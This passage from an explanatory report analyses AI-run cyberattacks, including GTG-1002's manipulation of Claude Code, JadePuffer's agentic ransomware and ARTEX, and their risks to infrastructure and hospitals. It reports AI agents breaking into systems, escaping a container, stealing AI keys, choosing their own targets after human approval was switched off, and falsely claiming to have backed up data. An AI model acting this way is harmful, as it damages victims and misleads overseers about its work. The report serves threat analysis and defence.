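Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a second operation, which the company detected in September 2025. Anthropic called the group behind it GTG-1002 and had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. The group manipulated Claude Code into doing 80–90% of the intrusion work, from reconnaissance to gathering the stolen files in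 one place.

The share of the work done by AI is useful for estimating the scale of attacks, but it doesn't measure autonomy. A spy who picks the target and decides when to break in may do a tenth of the work and still make every important decision. If people do 20% of the work on each intrusion, the same staff can handle five times as many intrusions as they could without AI. If they do only 10%, they can handle ten times as many. An increase in the AI's share from 80% to 90% could therefore double the number of victims.

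GTG-1002 belongs at Level 3 because the AI did most of the technical work after people chose the targets. The group didn't demand a ransom, but a criminal would go through the same phases to steal data for extortion. The main weakness of the evidence is that it comes only from Anthropic, which could see what the attackers asked its model to do but had a much less direct view of what happened inside the victims' networks.

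### JadePuffer

Sysdig, which sells cloud security software, calls the operator of a late June 2026 attack JadePuffer. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) described the attack as the first documented case of ransomware run by an AI agent.

The agent broke into a server through a known flaw in Langflow, a popular program for building AI applications. It searched the server for passwords and for keys to cloud and AI services, copied Langflow's database, and looked for other machines it could reach. It also set the server to contact the attacker every half hour.

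Its real target was a separate server that a business was using. The server held a database and Nacos, a service that stores the settings other programs need to run. The agent encrypted all 1,342 Nacos settings, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then deleted whole databases. In total it sent more than 600 separate pieces of code, which Clark calls payloads.

Clark's best evidence that a model was running the attack is how quickly the agent fixed a failed login. The agent had created an administrator account for itself in Nacos, but it couldn't log in. Twelve seconds after the failed login, it was testing two possible causes at once. Nineteen seconds later, it sent 15 lines of code that deleted the faulty account and created a new one correctly. The next login worked. Clark argues that a person would need much longer than 31 seconds to read the error, find the cause and write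 the fix.

The agent's other corrections were also specific to what had gone wrong. When it couldn't delete one database because another depended on it, the agent switched off the check that was blocking the deletion and tried again. An ordinary script can retry a failed step quickly, but it usually can't work out the cause of a new kind of failure.

Clark gives three other reasons for thinking that a model ran the attack. One is that the code was full of comments explaining each step, including which databases offered the best return. People rarely annotate code they will use only once, while models do so by default. As with the zero-day script that Google studied, the comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that nobody was supervising the model.

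In sessions weeks apart, the agent also read ordinary text that someone had planted on the target and acted on its meaning, which a person could do but a simple scanner couldn't. The speed of the corrections makes a human typist unlikely, and the response to the text makes a fixed script unlikely. Together, these observations are strong evidence of an agent.

Clark's remaining evidence is the Bitcoin address in the ransom note, which appears as an example in Bitcoin's developer documentation. The model may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, so the operator may have supplied it. Clark says Sysdig can't tell which explanation is right, so the address adds little to the case for autonomy.

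### Why JadePuffer failed as extortion

The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it. According to Clark, the victim couldn't have recovered the settings even by paying. This is the kind of hidden error described above.

The data theft is doubtful too. According to a comment in the agent's code, it had already copied the databases to another server before deleting them, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy there. Sysdig did see the agent break in, steal passwords and cause serious destruction, and the victim had no way to buy its data back.

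Scholes reports that Expel's Aaron Walton took these mistakes as signs of an unskilled operator. The case is still worrying for possible victims, because an unskilled person apparently managed to destroy a working business's data, and an attacker who can't restore data does more lasting damage than one who can.

Known techniques were enough for the agent. It attacked Nacos using a flaw from 2021 and a default security key that had been public since 2020. Security consultant John Bambenek told TechTarget that the important detail was that the entry flaw was already known. Basic maintenance would probably have stopped this attack, but neglected systems like these are common.

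### What the human did

Clark said in an interview for CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* (2026) that a person had set up the JadePuffer operation, pointed it at a victim, and provided the server that controlled it and the server meant for stolen data. His account corrected some early coverage that had described JadePuffer as running "without any human oversight", as HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* recounts.

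Someone probably also supplied the password for the business's database. The agent used it to log in with the highest level of access, but Sysdig never saw the agent steal it. Clark's original report describes the password's origin as unknown, while CyberScoop infers that a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in. If so, the agent didn't get from the Langflow server to the database on its own, which would have been one of the harder parts of the attack.

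Clark's clarification is consistent with Level 3. The term "end-to-end" fits only the technical work between the set-up and the ransom note.

Sysdig's evidence also has limits. The planted text suggests that the Langflow server was a decoy set up to attract attackers, although Clark doesn't say so directly. A decoy would have given Sysdig a good record of what the agent did on that server, but much of what Sysdig knows about the business's server comes from the code the agent sent there. Sysdig is the only source for most of the details, and it hadn't seen operations against other victims when Clark spoke to CyberScoop.

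### Ransomware aimed at AI models

JadePuffer came back to the same Langflow server in July. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) linked the two attacks through the contact address in the ransom notes. This time the operator had a purpose-built ransomware program, which Sysdig calls ENCFORGE. It looks for about 180 file types, including trained AI models, their training data and the indexes that AI applications search.

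The new program solved the missing-key problem. It encrypts files with one key, then encrypts that key with a public key. The operator keeps the matching private key, so a victim who paid could, at least in principle, get the files back. The operator had replaced the agent's improvised encryption with a finished program, much as a ransomware-as-a-service affiliate would lease one. Using a finished program is an easy way to remove a weak step from an agent's work.

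The agent still had to get the ransomware running. Langflow was in a container, an isolated part of the machine, and the first attempt to download the ransomware failed. The agent wrote six scripts in under five and a half minutes, correcting faults as it went, until it had a way out of the container. This is better evidence that the agent could recover from errors than the failed login was, because it had to change its plan as well as its code.

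Clark estimates that rebuilding one specialised model would cost a company $75,000 to $500,000. A model is a set of files that can be copied like any others, so his argument that a trained model can't simply be restored is true only if the company has no backup. A company with an out-of-date backup would still lose the training done since, and losing the training data at the same time would be much worse.

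ENCFORGE can't send files anywhere, and Sysdig saw no data theft in this attack, so the operator's only leverage was the encryption. If the Langflow server was a decoy, nobody lost a real model, and the attack shows what the operator was preparing to do rather than harm already done.

### Agents that chose their own targets

Choosing a victim is one of the tasks that separate Level 4 from Level 3, and one agent has done part of it. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking*, a security company's advisory based on other researchers' work, describes an agent that ran on a DeepSeek model. Its operator started it with a chat message and had reportedly switched off the human approval requirement. When its attack on Langflow failed, the agent searched for more valuable targets, chose another program, n8n, and obtained exploit code for it. The agent chose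 a type of software to attack, which is easier than judging which organisations could pay a ransom.

AI agents in laboratory tests also reached real systems in July 2026, as in the OpenAI test mentioned above. These incidents don't fit the scale well, because the testers weren't criminals and nobody demanded money. But they show that an agent can attack an organisation that no person chose. A criminal's agent might make the same kind of error, and its operator would have less reason to stop it.

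### 3AM and the British schools

3AM is a ransomware-as-a-service group. Researchers first saw its encryption program in 2023. In September 2026, one of its affiliates attacked a group of British schools. Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (2026) gives the timeline, based on Bitdefender's investigation. Bitdefender couldn't determine how the attacker first got in.

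The earliest recorded activity was on September 10, when the attacker took passwords from the schools' backup system. Over the next few days, the attacker used stolen administrator passwords to run commands on other machines, created two secret administrator accounts, and copied out 40 finance files. On September 19, the attacker linked three separate networks of accounts so that one secret account could reach other schools. This took about three hours and gave the attacker access to 50 machines. After trying to remove the security software, the attacker encrypted 37 of those machines.

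Baciu divides AI attacks into three kinds. In an AI-generated attack, a model writes the malware. In an AI-assisted attack, people build the tools and use AI to work faster. In an AI-operated attack, a model chooses commands, reads the results and adjusts. The 3AM attack didn't fit any one of these, so Bitdefender called it a hybrid.

### Telling a person from a model by timing

The argument depends on how long the attacker waited between commands. A person takes longer to rewrite a whole command than to change one word, but a model can do either in seconds, so the size of the change should have little effect on its delay.

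Bitdefender concluded from the timing of the attacker's commands that a person was probably choosing each task while a model handled the retries. On September 13, the attacker reran a command unchanged after 41 seconds, tried a version with one small change 49 seconds later, and tried a complete rewrite for a different tool 47 seconds after that. Across nine retries, the delay was between 40 and 101 seconds, however much the command had changed. Starting a new task took longer, with the commands before that day's retries between two and 16 minutes apart.

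This is reasonable evidence that a model wrote many of the commands, but it doesn't show who was running them. The attacker waited 41 seconds before repeating a command unchanged, so most of the delay may have been spent waiting for the previous command to finish, not writing the next one. An experienced intruder might also have had both versions of the command ready and pasted in the second.

A person could also have copied commands from a chatbot, pasted them into the victim's network and copied the errors back. Bitdefender acknowledged this possibility because it had no access to the attacker's machine and couldn't identify the model. The 3AM attacker took at least 40 seconds to retry, which is long enough to copy and paste by hand, whereas JadePuffer's agent took 12 to 19 seconds between steps while it was fixing its login.

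Other traces also suggest that AI was involved. One command tried to reach the schools' backup software through the wrong port and with the wrong login method, a mistake typical of a model working from memory. The attacker also left labelled output and numbered versions of the same script. People make such mistakes and number their scripts too, so each clue is weak by itself. Together with the timing, they make it likely that AI helped, but they are much weaker evidence of an agent acting alone than JadePuffer's 31-second correction.

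3AM belongs at Level 2 whether the attacker used an agent or a chatbot, because a person seems to have decided what to do next. Although it was less autonomous than JadePuffer, it was a more complete ransomware attack and probably did more harm. The attacker stole files, accessed the backup system's passwords, spread between schools and used a purpose-built program to encrypt most of the machines within reach.

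AI doesn't seem to have made the attack unusually quick. Nine days passed between the first recorded activity and the encryption, compared with eight between the break-in and the ransom note at Colonial Pipeline. AI may have helped the attacker mainly by reducing their work. Bitdefender thought this division of labour made economic sense and expected more attacks like it in 2027, according to ITPro's *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (2026), but that forecast is based on one case.

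### ARTEX

ARTEX gave many attackers a ready-made agent system. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it in July 2026 for penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a network with its owner's permission. It has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to one or more outside models. Its agents then turn the user's instructions into a series of tasks.

On November 13, the FBI warned that various attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. They targeted finance, government, energy, health care, telecommunications and several other sectors. The FBI did not name any hospital or government department as a confirmed victim in the alert, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026).

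In some cases, attackers using ARTEX went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) says this was the fastest result, not an average. Kiến Thức's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc dùng AI tự động hóa tấn công* (2026) traces the figure to Microsoft data that the FBI cited. Similarly, agents in the PaperCut attack took less than two and a half hours to get from their first command on a victim's server to control of its network. The ARTEX figure doesn't show how much time the tool usually saves, because there are no times for slower and failed attempts, or for human intruders facing the same targets.

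One attacker used ARTEX and Claude Code to steal personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, an American security company, thought with moderate confidence that the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker motivated by money. CrowdStrike based this on the choice of tool and on instructions written in Chinese. The institutions lacked basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, so the attack is weak evidence that ARTEX can defeat good security.

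ConnectWise makes software for managing other companies' computers. In October, attackers used the stolen identities of applications connected to its backup service to try to enter its customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that they gained access to more than 2,250 customers. But the FBI statement that gave this figure, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* (2026), refers to "attempted authentication", meaning attempts to sign in.

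The number of actual break-ins was probably much lower. The security company Huntress found at least 162 compromised customers, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). That is about 7% of the 2,250, though Huntress may not have seen every case. The stolen identities also explain much of the attackers' success, and they would have been useful even without AI.

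Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, had a similarly low success rate. CrowdStrike says it used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and got into at least nine. As with ransomware crews, that rate may still be enough for the group's purposes.

ARTEX has also spread beyond spies and lone criminals. South Korean police arrested seven people accused of attacking more than 90 organisations and stealing about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. The FBI believes the tool lets people with minimal expertise run several complex attacks at once. The arrests fit that view, but they don't show how skilled the suspects already were.

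At its most independent, ARTEX works at Level 3, since a person gives it a goal and its agents carry out the intrusion. Some users probably direct it much more closely. In the attacks linked to it so far, attackers have mostly stolen data and access rather than encrypting files, but they could add leased ransomware once ARTEX had gained control.

### Cheap models and stolen accounts

The FBI found that attackers running ARTEX mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. These were cheap and capable, and showed no obvious safeguards when users described the work as penetration testing. The PaperCut attacker also used a DeepSeek model. Attackers therefore don't need the strongest American models to break into poorly protected systems.

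Some attackers don't pay for the AI models they use. Amazon's threat intelligence team ran decoy systems that recorded attacks between October 3 and November 5, 2026. The team attributed the attacks to ARTEX agents with moderate confidence. The agents searched for login keys to commercial AI models, and the attackers used the stolen keys to pay for further searches. JadePuffer's agent had also searched for AI keys, including those for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini.

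Amazon could not confirm what the agents claimed to have achieved outside its decoys. JadePuffer's unsupported claim that it had backed up the databases is a good reason to treat such claims with caution. An agent's record shows which commands it sent, but investigators need evidence from the victim's systems to know whether the commands worked.

ARTEX's developer removed the original in October and said there would be no more public versions, but the tool will be hard to withdraw because modified copies and a paid edition called ARTEX PRO still circulate. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. The number of criminal users could be higher or lower, because some panels probably belong to legitimate testers and the count misses panels behind firewalls.

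### How many attacks involve AI?

The most widely repeated estimate is that AI powered 80.83% of some 2,800 ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. It comes from a 2025 working paper by MIT Sloan's cybersecurity group and the company Safe Security, as reported in *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025). The working paper described attackers using agents that could run campaigns from reconnaissance to extortion. MIT reportedly withdrew it later.

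The claim about agents is hard to believe. The attacks in the data happened before Anthropic's first report on Claude Code, and Singer and colleagues found that, without special tools, even leading models from 2025 usually got lost in simulated networks. Criminals could hardly have run most of the world's ransomware attacks with much weaker models. A figure near 80% would be more plausible if it included any use of AI, such as correcting the English in a phishing email, but it would then be very weak evidence about autonomous attacks.

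In a survey by the security company Semperis, 84% of victims reported being affected by AI-enabled attacks, but victims are poorly placed to judge whether AI was involved. Bitdefender had detailed records of the 3AM attack and still couldn't tell whether an agent had run the commands or a person had pasted them from a chatbot. A company that has just lost its files will usually know much less. A well-written email or a fast attack may look like the work of AI even if people did everything.

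The security company Orange Cyberdefense, by contrast, found no fully automated case. AI could still play some part in most attacks, because a criminal can use a chatbot to translate a ransom note without automating the intrusion. The finding is also compatible with JadePuffer, since a person chose that victim and set up the servers. A useful count would need to record what the AI did in each phase of the attack, but few victims have the evidence to establish this.

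Known cases are also a biased sample. JadePuffer's agent wrote comments in its code explaining its actions, and the operator of exploit_agent left a server open to the internet. ARTEX is easy to recognise because many attackers use the same software. A careful criminal who removes a model's comments, slows its commands and uses a private tool would leave much less evidence, and investigators could mistake the agent's work for a person's. The true number of agent-run attacks is therefore probably higher than the number publicly reported.

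## What would it mean for power, water and hospitals?

A ransomware agent could stop an essential service in three ways. It could lock the office systems and lead the operator to shut down the service, as happened at Colonial Pipeline. It could get into the operational technology (OT) that controls the machines and interfere with them. Or it could hit a supplier that many operators share, so that they all stop at once. Models are much closer to disrupting offices and suppliers than to damaging machinery, because offices and most shared suppliers run on ordinary IT.

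### When the office systems fail

An attacker can stop industrial equipment without knowing anything about it. Computer Weekly's *Global conflicts accelerate cyber threats against UK CNI* gives the example of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, whose production lines stopped in 2025 after a ransomware attack that wasn't aimed at industrial equipment. A utility can depend just as much on its office systems if it needs them to schedule work or track what it has delivered.

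Ransomware can also spread from a company's office network into the network that controls its equipment. This happened to an American gas operator in February 2020, and the ransomware encrypted systems that staff used to monitor the equipment. Hammer reports in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a newsletter based on official records, that the malware never affected the controllers and the operator never lost control. The company still shut down for about two days.

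Control screens often run on Windows, so ransomware written for office computers can lock them too. Computer Weekly reports that companies routinely file such cases as IT incidents because the machines run Windows. Counts of ransomware in operational technology are therefore probably too low. The article also reports that 119 ransomware groups affected more than 3,300 industrial organisations in a year.

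The results from The Last Ones suggest that some models could take over a small water company's office network. The company might then lose its control screens as well as its billing. If it did, customers' water supply would depend on whether staff could run the pumps without those screens.

### Why machinery is harder to attack

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which run most industrial equipment, communicate through specialised protocols that ordinary ransomware crews have had no reason to learn.

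An attacker who knows the protocol can send a command, but also has to know what the command will do at that particular site. Two water plants may use the same controller for different jobs, so knowledge of one may be little help at the other. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that the few attackers who reach machinery differ mainly in whether they understand it well enough to break it. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky described many recent attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". One attacker changed the login details of a food plant's central controller and locked the operators out. In a separate case, an attacker wiped a controller's configuration. Either action could stop production without the attacker understanding much about the process.

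Deliberate physical damage has taken far more work. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear programme, took years, and the attackers built a physical copy of the Iranian centrifuge systems to test it on, according to Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relaying a Financial Times article.

Many plants also have separate safety systems that shut down the process if, say, the pressure gets too high. An attacker who wants an explosion has to defeat these as well. In 2017, hackers linked to Russia got into the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant. According to *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, an account of the same Financial Times article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, the intrusion could have caused a major accident if the malware hadn't unexpectedly made the plant shut down.

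When the controls fail, staff can sometimes run the equipment by hand. In November 2023, attackers took over a controller at a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, that supplied two townships. The operators disconnected the controller and ran the station manually. Colonial found this much harder to do on its 5,500-mile pipeline.

If an attack breaks machinery, recovery is slow. Stuart Madnick, an MIT engineering professor whose team has made pumps burn in laboratory attacks, told NBC Los Angeles that a power plant damaged by fire would be out for weeks or months because many of its parts are custom-made (*‘Cyber-physical attacks' fueled by AI are a growing threat, experts say*).

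### Why it is still easy to reach

OT is often badly protected against someone who knows how to use it. Operators log in from home and equipment makers from other states, which saves travel and lets a very small crew run a plant, but each connection is also a possible way in for an attacker. In May 2024, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic federal cybersecurity requirements. Some had never changed default passwords, while others let all staff share one login or left former employees' accounts open. The country has about 50,000 community water systems, and Hammer notes that most are small and have no IT department.

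Robert Lee, chief executive of the OT security company Dragos, thinks the difficulty of attacking this equipment is partly why its owners protected it so poorly. If he is right, a model that gives attackers the knowledge they lack would weaken OT security more than office security, which has relied less on attackers' ignorance.

Patching faster is also risky. American officials blamed hurried updates for outages in late 2026 that blocked Microsoft email in 70 countries and halted air traffic across the US. A bad update to a pump controller could cut off water just as an attack could.

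### Which obstacles does a model lower?

Markus Mueller of the OT security company Nozomi Networks told Axios' Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, that before AI, an attacker might have had to buy a controller or read through technical manuals to learn how it worked. A language model can read the manuals and write the code. Lee adds that a model can also study past industrial accidents. He expects the hackers who attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 to use models to learn from the data they have collected.

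The table gives this reference's own judgement of how much this helps.

| Obstacle | How much a model lowers it |
|---|---|
| Specialised protocols | A lot, since manuals and code libraries are public |
| Finding the OT from the office network | A lot, if the two networks are connected |
| Equipment unique to each site | Partly: it can interpret stolen drawings and settings, but someone has to steal them first |
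| Testing an attack before using it | A little, since a simulation is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of the site |
| Safety systems | A little, since the attacker must still get into them separately, and some are mechanical |
| Staff who can run the plant by hand | Not at all |

The need for testing may be the hardest obstacle for attackers to remove. The retries that help an AI agent in an office network are riskier in a plant, where one wrong command can trip a safety system, stop the process and alert engineers. This obstacle protects people better from explosions than from outages. A mistaken command that stops the pumps may give a ransomware crew all the leverage it wants.

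### The Cooling Tower test

AISI's second cyber range, Cooling Tower, tests whether a model can carry out a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it. GPT-5.5 also failed, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

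Both models got stuck on the IT steps, so their failures showed very little about how they would handle the controllers. AISI said so about Mythos Preview at the time. In May, it reported that a newer version of that model finished the range in three of ten attempts.

If the steps within each range were independent and equally hard, this version would have succeeded at about 98% of steps on The Last Ones and 84% on Cooling Tower. The steps in the industrial range are therefore probably bigger or harder, though ten attempts give only a rough estimate of either rate.

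Cooling Tower shows that a model can get through an IT network and attack a simulated industrial system without human direction. It is weaker evidence that a model could do the same at a real plant because it, like The Last Ones, has no defenders. A real plant also has years of undocumented changes and workers who may notice that a pump sounds wrong.

### The Monterrey water utility

In January 2026, an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. The attacker had been breaking into Mexican government organisations since December. Researchers at Gambit Security later recovered a large collection of the attacker's material. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analysed more than 350 items from it, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

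The attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and build and run the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program for use inside the network and kept adding to it as parts failed. Another tool, for controlling compromised machines, went from basic to professional within two days.

While mapping the office network, Claude found a server that passed data between the office and the OT. The attacker hadn't asked it to look for industrial systems and showed no meaningful knowledge of them. Claude recognised what the server was, rated it an important target and noticed that only a single password protected it. It then researched the manufacturer's documentation, drew up a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the OT in any other way.

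AI identified a target for this attacker within hours of the first break-in. A person would usually need considerably longer to map such a network and work out which machines mattered. The attack failed at a login page, but it might have succeeded at a utility that had kept the default password.

The case falls between Levels 2 and 3 on the scale above, since the attacker set the tasks but Claude chose this target and how to attack it. Dragos concluded that AI hadn't given the attacker any new OT-specific capability, and reported that it wasn't seeing AI autonomously disrupt infrastructure anywhere. The company sells OT monitoring, so it had little commercial reason to downplay the danger.

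### Access and physical effect

In August 2026, five American agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against a widely used family of Siemens controllers (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). The main targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. Some of the targeted models are safety controllers.

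The scripts could read and change data on a controller. The agencies thought the attackers were probably learning about their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. They also wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required", though they gave no measurements. The attackers relied on known flaws, weak passwords and controllers that anyone could reach from the internet, so AI mainly helped them use existing weaknesses.

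Other attacks that summer did have physical effects. In July, hackers attacked the operational technology of 30 community water systems in Minnesota, with signs of Iranian involvement, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*. Sabin reports that attacks on American water systems changed water pressure in some towns, and that officials told residents to boil water as a precaution. She also cites a Telegraph report that Iranian-backed hackers caused a British power plant to shut down for four days. The wider power supply was unaffected, and neither the type of plant nor the devices involved had become public.

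| Case | Access gained | Physical effect | AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey, January | Office network, but not the OT | None known | Found the link to the OT and tried to get through it |
| Siemens controllers, August | Ability to read and change data on some controllers | None reported by the agencies | Helped write the scripts |
| American water systems, summer | OT in some towns | Pressure changes and precautionary boil-water notices | Possible but not established |
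| British power plant, summer | Unknown | A four-day shutdown | Unknown |

Two of the four cases have clear evidence of AI, but the only known physical effects were in the other two. AI may still have helped with the water attacks, because the AI-generated scripts targeted a kind of device that played a key part in them. Mueller had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the American and British cases.

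Attacks with physical effects are still uncommon. The security vendor Waterfall counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. Hammer found no cyberattack that had blacked out the American grid or contaminated American tap water. In one of the more serious earlier cases, attackers made a water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, overflow for 30 to 45 minutes in January 2024.

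But TechTarget also cites a warning from Dragos that several groups are now studying control loops, the cycles in which a controller reads a sensor and adjusts a machine. Dragos said this removes the last practical barrier between access and physical consequences. That may be an overstatement, since an attacker who understands a control loop still has to get past the safety systems.

### Change Healthcare

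The largest disruption to American health care from ransomware began at Change Healthcare, a company owned by the insurance group UnitedHealth. Change Healthcare passes claims and payments between hospitals, pharmacies and insurers, and handled about 15 billion transactions a year. On February 12, 2024, an intruder used a stolen password to enter a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that the attackers deployed the ransomware nine days later.

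UnitedHealth disconnected Change's systems to contain the attack. Pharmacies across the country then struggled to check patients' insurance, and hospitals couldn't send bills or get insurers' approval for treatment. When the American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, 74% reported a direct effect on patient care and 94% a financial effect. The hospitals couldn't have prevented this by patching their own machines, because the systems that went down were Change's.

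The company paid a $22 million ransom in bitcoin to the group responsible, ALPHV, also known as BlackCat. ALPHV's core members apparently kept the affiliate's share and disappeared. Another group, RansomHub, then claimed to have the stolen data and demanded more money. UnitedHealth eventually estimated that the breach affected about 190 million people, more than half the US population.

AI apparently played no part in this attack, but an AI agent would not have found any of it especially difficult. The intruder needed a stolen password and enough skill to move through an ordinary office-style network. A supplier of this size would probably have better monitoring than AISI's undefended ranges, but the missing login check shows that size doesn't guarantee good basic security.

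AI could make such failures more common even if no attacker sought them out, because a criminal who attacks whoever is vulnerable will reach important suppliers more often as the number of attacks grows. Suppose, for illustration, that one organisation in a thousand is a supplier whose failure would disrupt a whole sector. A human crew that completes 13 attacks a year, as in Murray and colleagues' estimates, would have about a 1% chance of hitting at least one. An operator whose agents completed 395 attacks, the number of organisations in the PaperCut campaign, would have about a 33% chance, although most of the PaperCut break-ins went no further than one server.

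Many organisations can also fail at once because they use the same software. In 2017, the self-spreading program WannaCry infected computers in more than 150 countries, including in hospitals, and a similar program called NotPetya caused damage estimated at $10 billion. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, told the Financial Times that his worst reasonable scenario was a more powerful attack of this kind that used AI and accidentally got out of control. Adevărul reports that he imagined ambulances turning back and shops unable to take payments. He didn't think the attack would need to be fully automated.

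### Do patients die?

Hospitals can usually still treat patients when their computers are down, but more slowly and with less information. Staff may have to work without a patient's allergy list, or wait for someone to carry a scan result across the building. Some hospitals also turn ambulances away.

*Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) gives the best-known estimate of how ransomware attacks on hospitals affect deaths. It combines records of attacks on American hospitals from 2016 to 2021 with insurance claims from Medicare, the government programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, and compares changes at the attacked hospitals with changes at hospitals that weren't attacked. The number of patients treated at the attacked hospitals fell by about a fifth in the first week.

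To measure deaths, the researchers focused on patients who were already in hospital when an attack began. Patients who arrive later may be unusually ill, because hospitals send easier cases elsewhere, so including them could make an attack look deadlier than it was. Among those already admitted, the share who died in hospital rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. The researchers estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years, or roughly 7 to 11 a year.

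That total excludes younger patients and anyone who died after an ambulance had to take them to a more distant hospital. It is also based on a fairly small number of attacked hospitals, which may have differed from the others in ways the comparison didn't account for. The estimate is good evidence that serious attacks on hospitals can kill people, but the exact number of deaths is uncertain.

A ransomware attack on one hospital also strains hospitals nearby. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff and colleagues, 2023) studied two San Diego emergency departments while a neighbouring hospital group was recovering from ransomware in May 2021. Compared with the four weeks before the attack, ambulance arrivals rose by 35%, and the number of patients who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled. Emergency alerts for suspected strokes,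 which need urgent treatment, rose from 59 to 103. The study covered one city and didn't show that anyone had died as a result, but counting harm only at the attacked hospitals would leave out these effects.

Individual deaths are hard to attribute to an attack because most of the patients were already seriously ill. One death followed the ransomware group Qilin's June 2024 attack on Synnovis, another shared supplier, which processes blood tests for several London hospitals. The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned operations. A year later, one of them, King's College Hospital, confirmed that a patient had died during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood test result was among the contributing factors.

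### How serious is the danger?

Dragos's Robert Lee told the Financial Times that the danger isn't as bad as people like to imagine, but is worse than most of them realise. Antena 3 reports that he thinks talk of an all-powerful autonomous AI distracts from the attacks people are already carrying out with AI's help. Lee still agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people will die. He considers deaths from attacks on operational technology (OT) a fairly safe prediction, given the combination of AI tools and poorly protected equipment.

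Both halves of his view fit the evidence. At Monterrey, a model working for someone who knew nothing about water systems found a route towards the machinery but couldn't get past a login page. That is far from a machine taking over the world's infrastructure, but a few years earlier the same attacker would probably have overlooked that server. Lee's prediction about deaths from attacks on OT is harder to assess, because it depends on attackers' choices as well as their abilities. The hospital studies don't support it directly, since those patients died after attacks on IT.

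Criminals have some reason to avoid hurting people. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that organised crime groups want money and that hurting people is bad for business. The same may not be true of state-backed saboteurs, or of political activists who can now learn about industrial equipment from an AI model. Even a criminal who wants to avoid harm has to be able to control the attack, and the PaperCut attacker's agents didn't always stay within the limits they were given.

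## What would it mean for national security?

A skilled intruder can work on only a few networks at once, which limits government hackers as well as ransomware crews. If agents did most of the work inside each network, a small state or criminal group could run a campaign that once needed a large team, and a country that already has such teams could run many more operations with the same people. The spies of GTG-1002 and the state-linked users of ARTEX have already started working this way.

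Running more operations helps attackers who will accept any target more than those who need a particular one. A ransomware crew doesn't much care which companies it gets into, but a government often wants a particular network at a particular time, such as a port's in the week that troops are due to sail. Suppose an agent succeeds against any one target 30% of the time, as Claude Mythos Preview first did on The Last Ones. A state that attacked 20 water companies would expect to get into about six. If its plan depended on three particular companies, it would have a less than 3% chance of getting into all of them. Agents are therefore better suited to causing disruption somewhere than to operations that need specific targets, at least until they become more reliable.

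Small states could build large hacking forces before AI, but it took years. North Korea trained its hackers over decades, and in February 2025 the FBI blamed the country for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. AI agents would most help governments that have a motive to hack but haven't spent years training people to do it.

### Sabotage disguised as ransomware

On June 27, 2017, computers across Ukraine began displaying a demand for $300 in bitcoin. The malware, NotPetya, had arrived in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It then spread by itself to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk.

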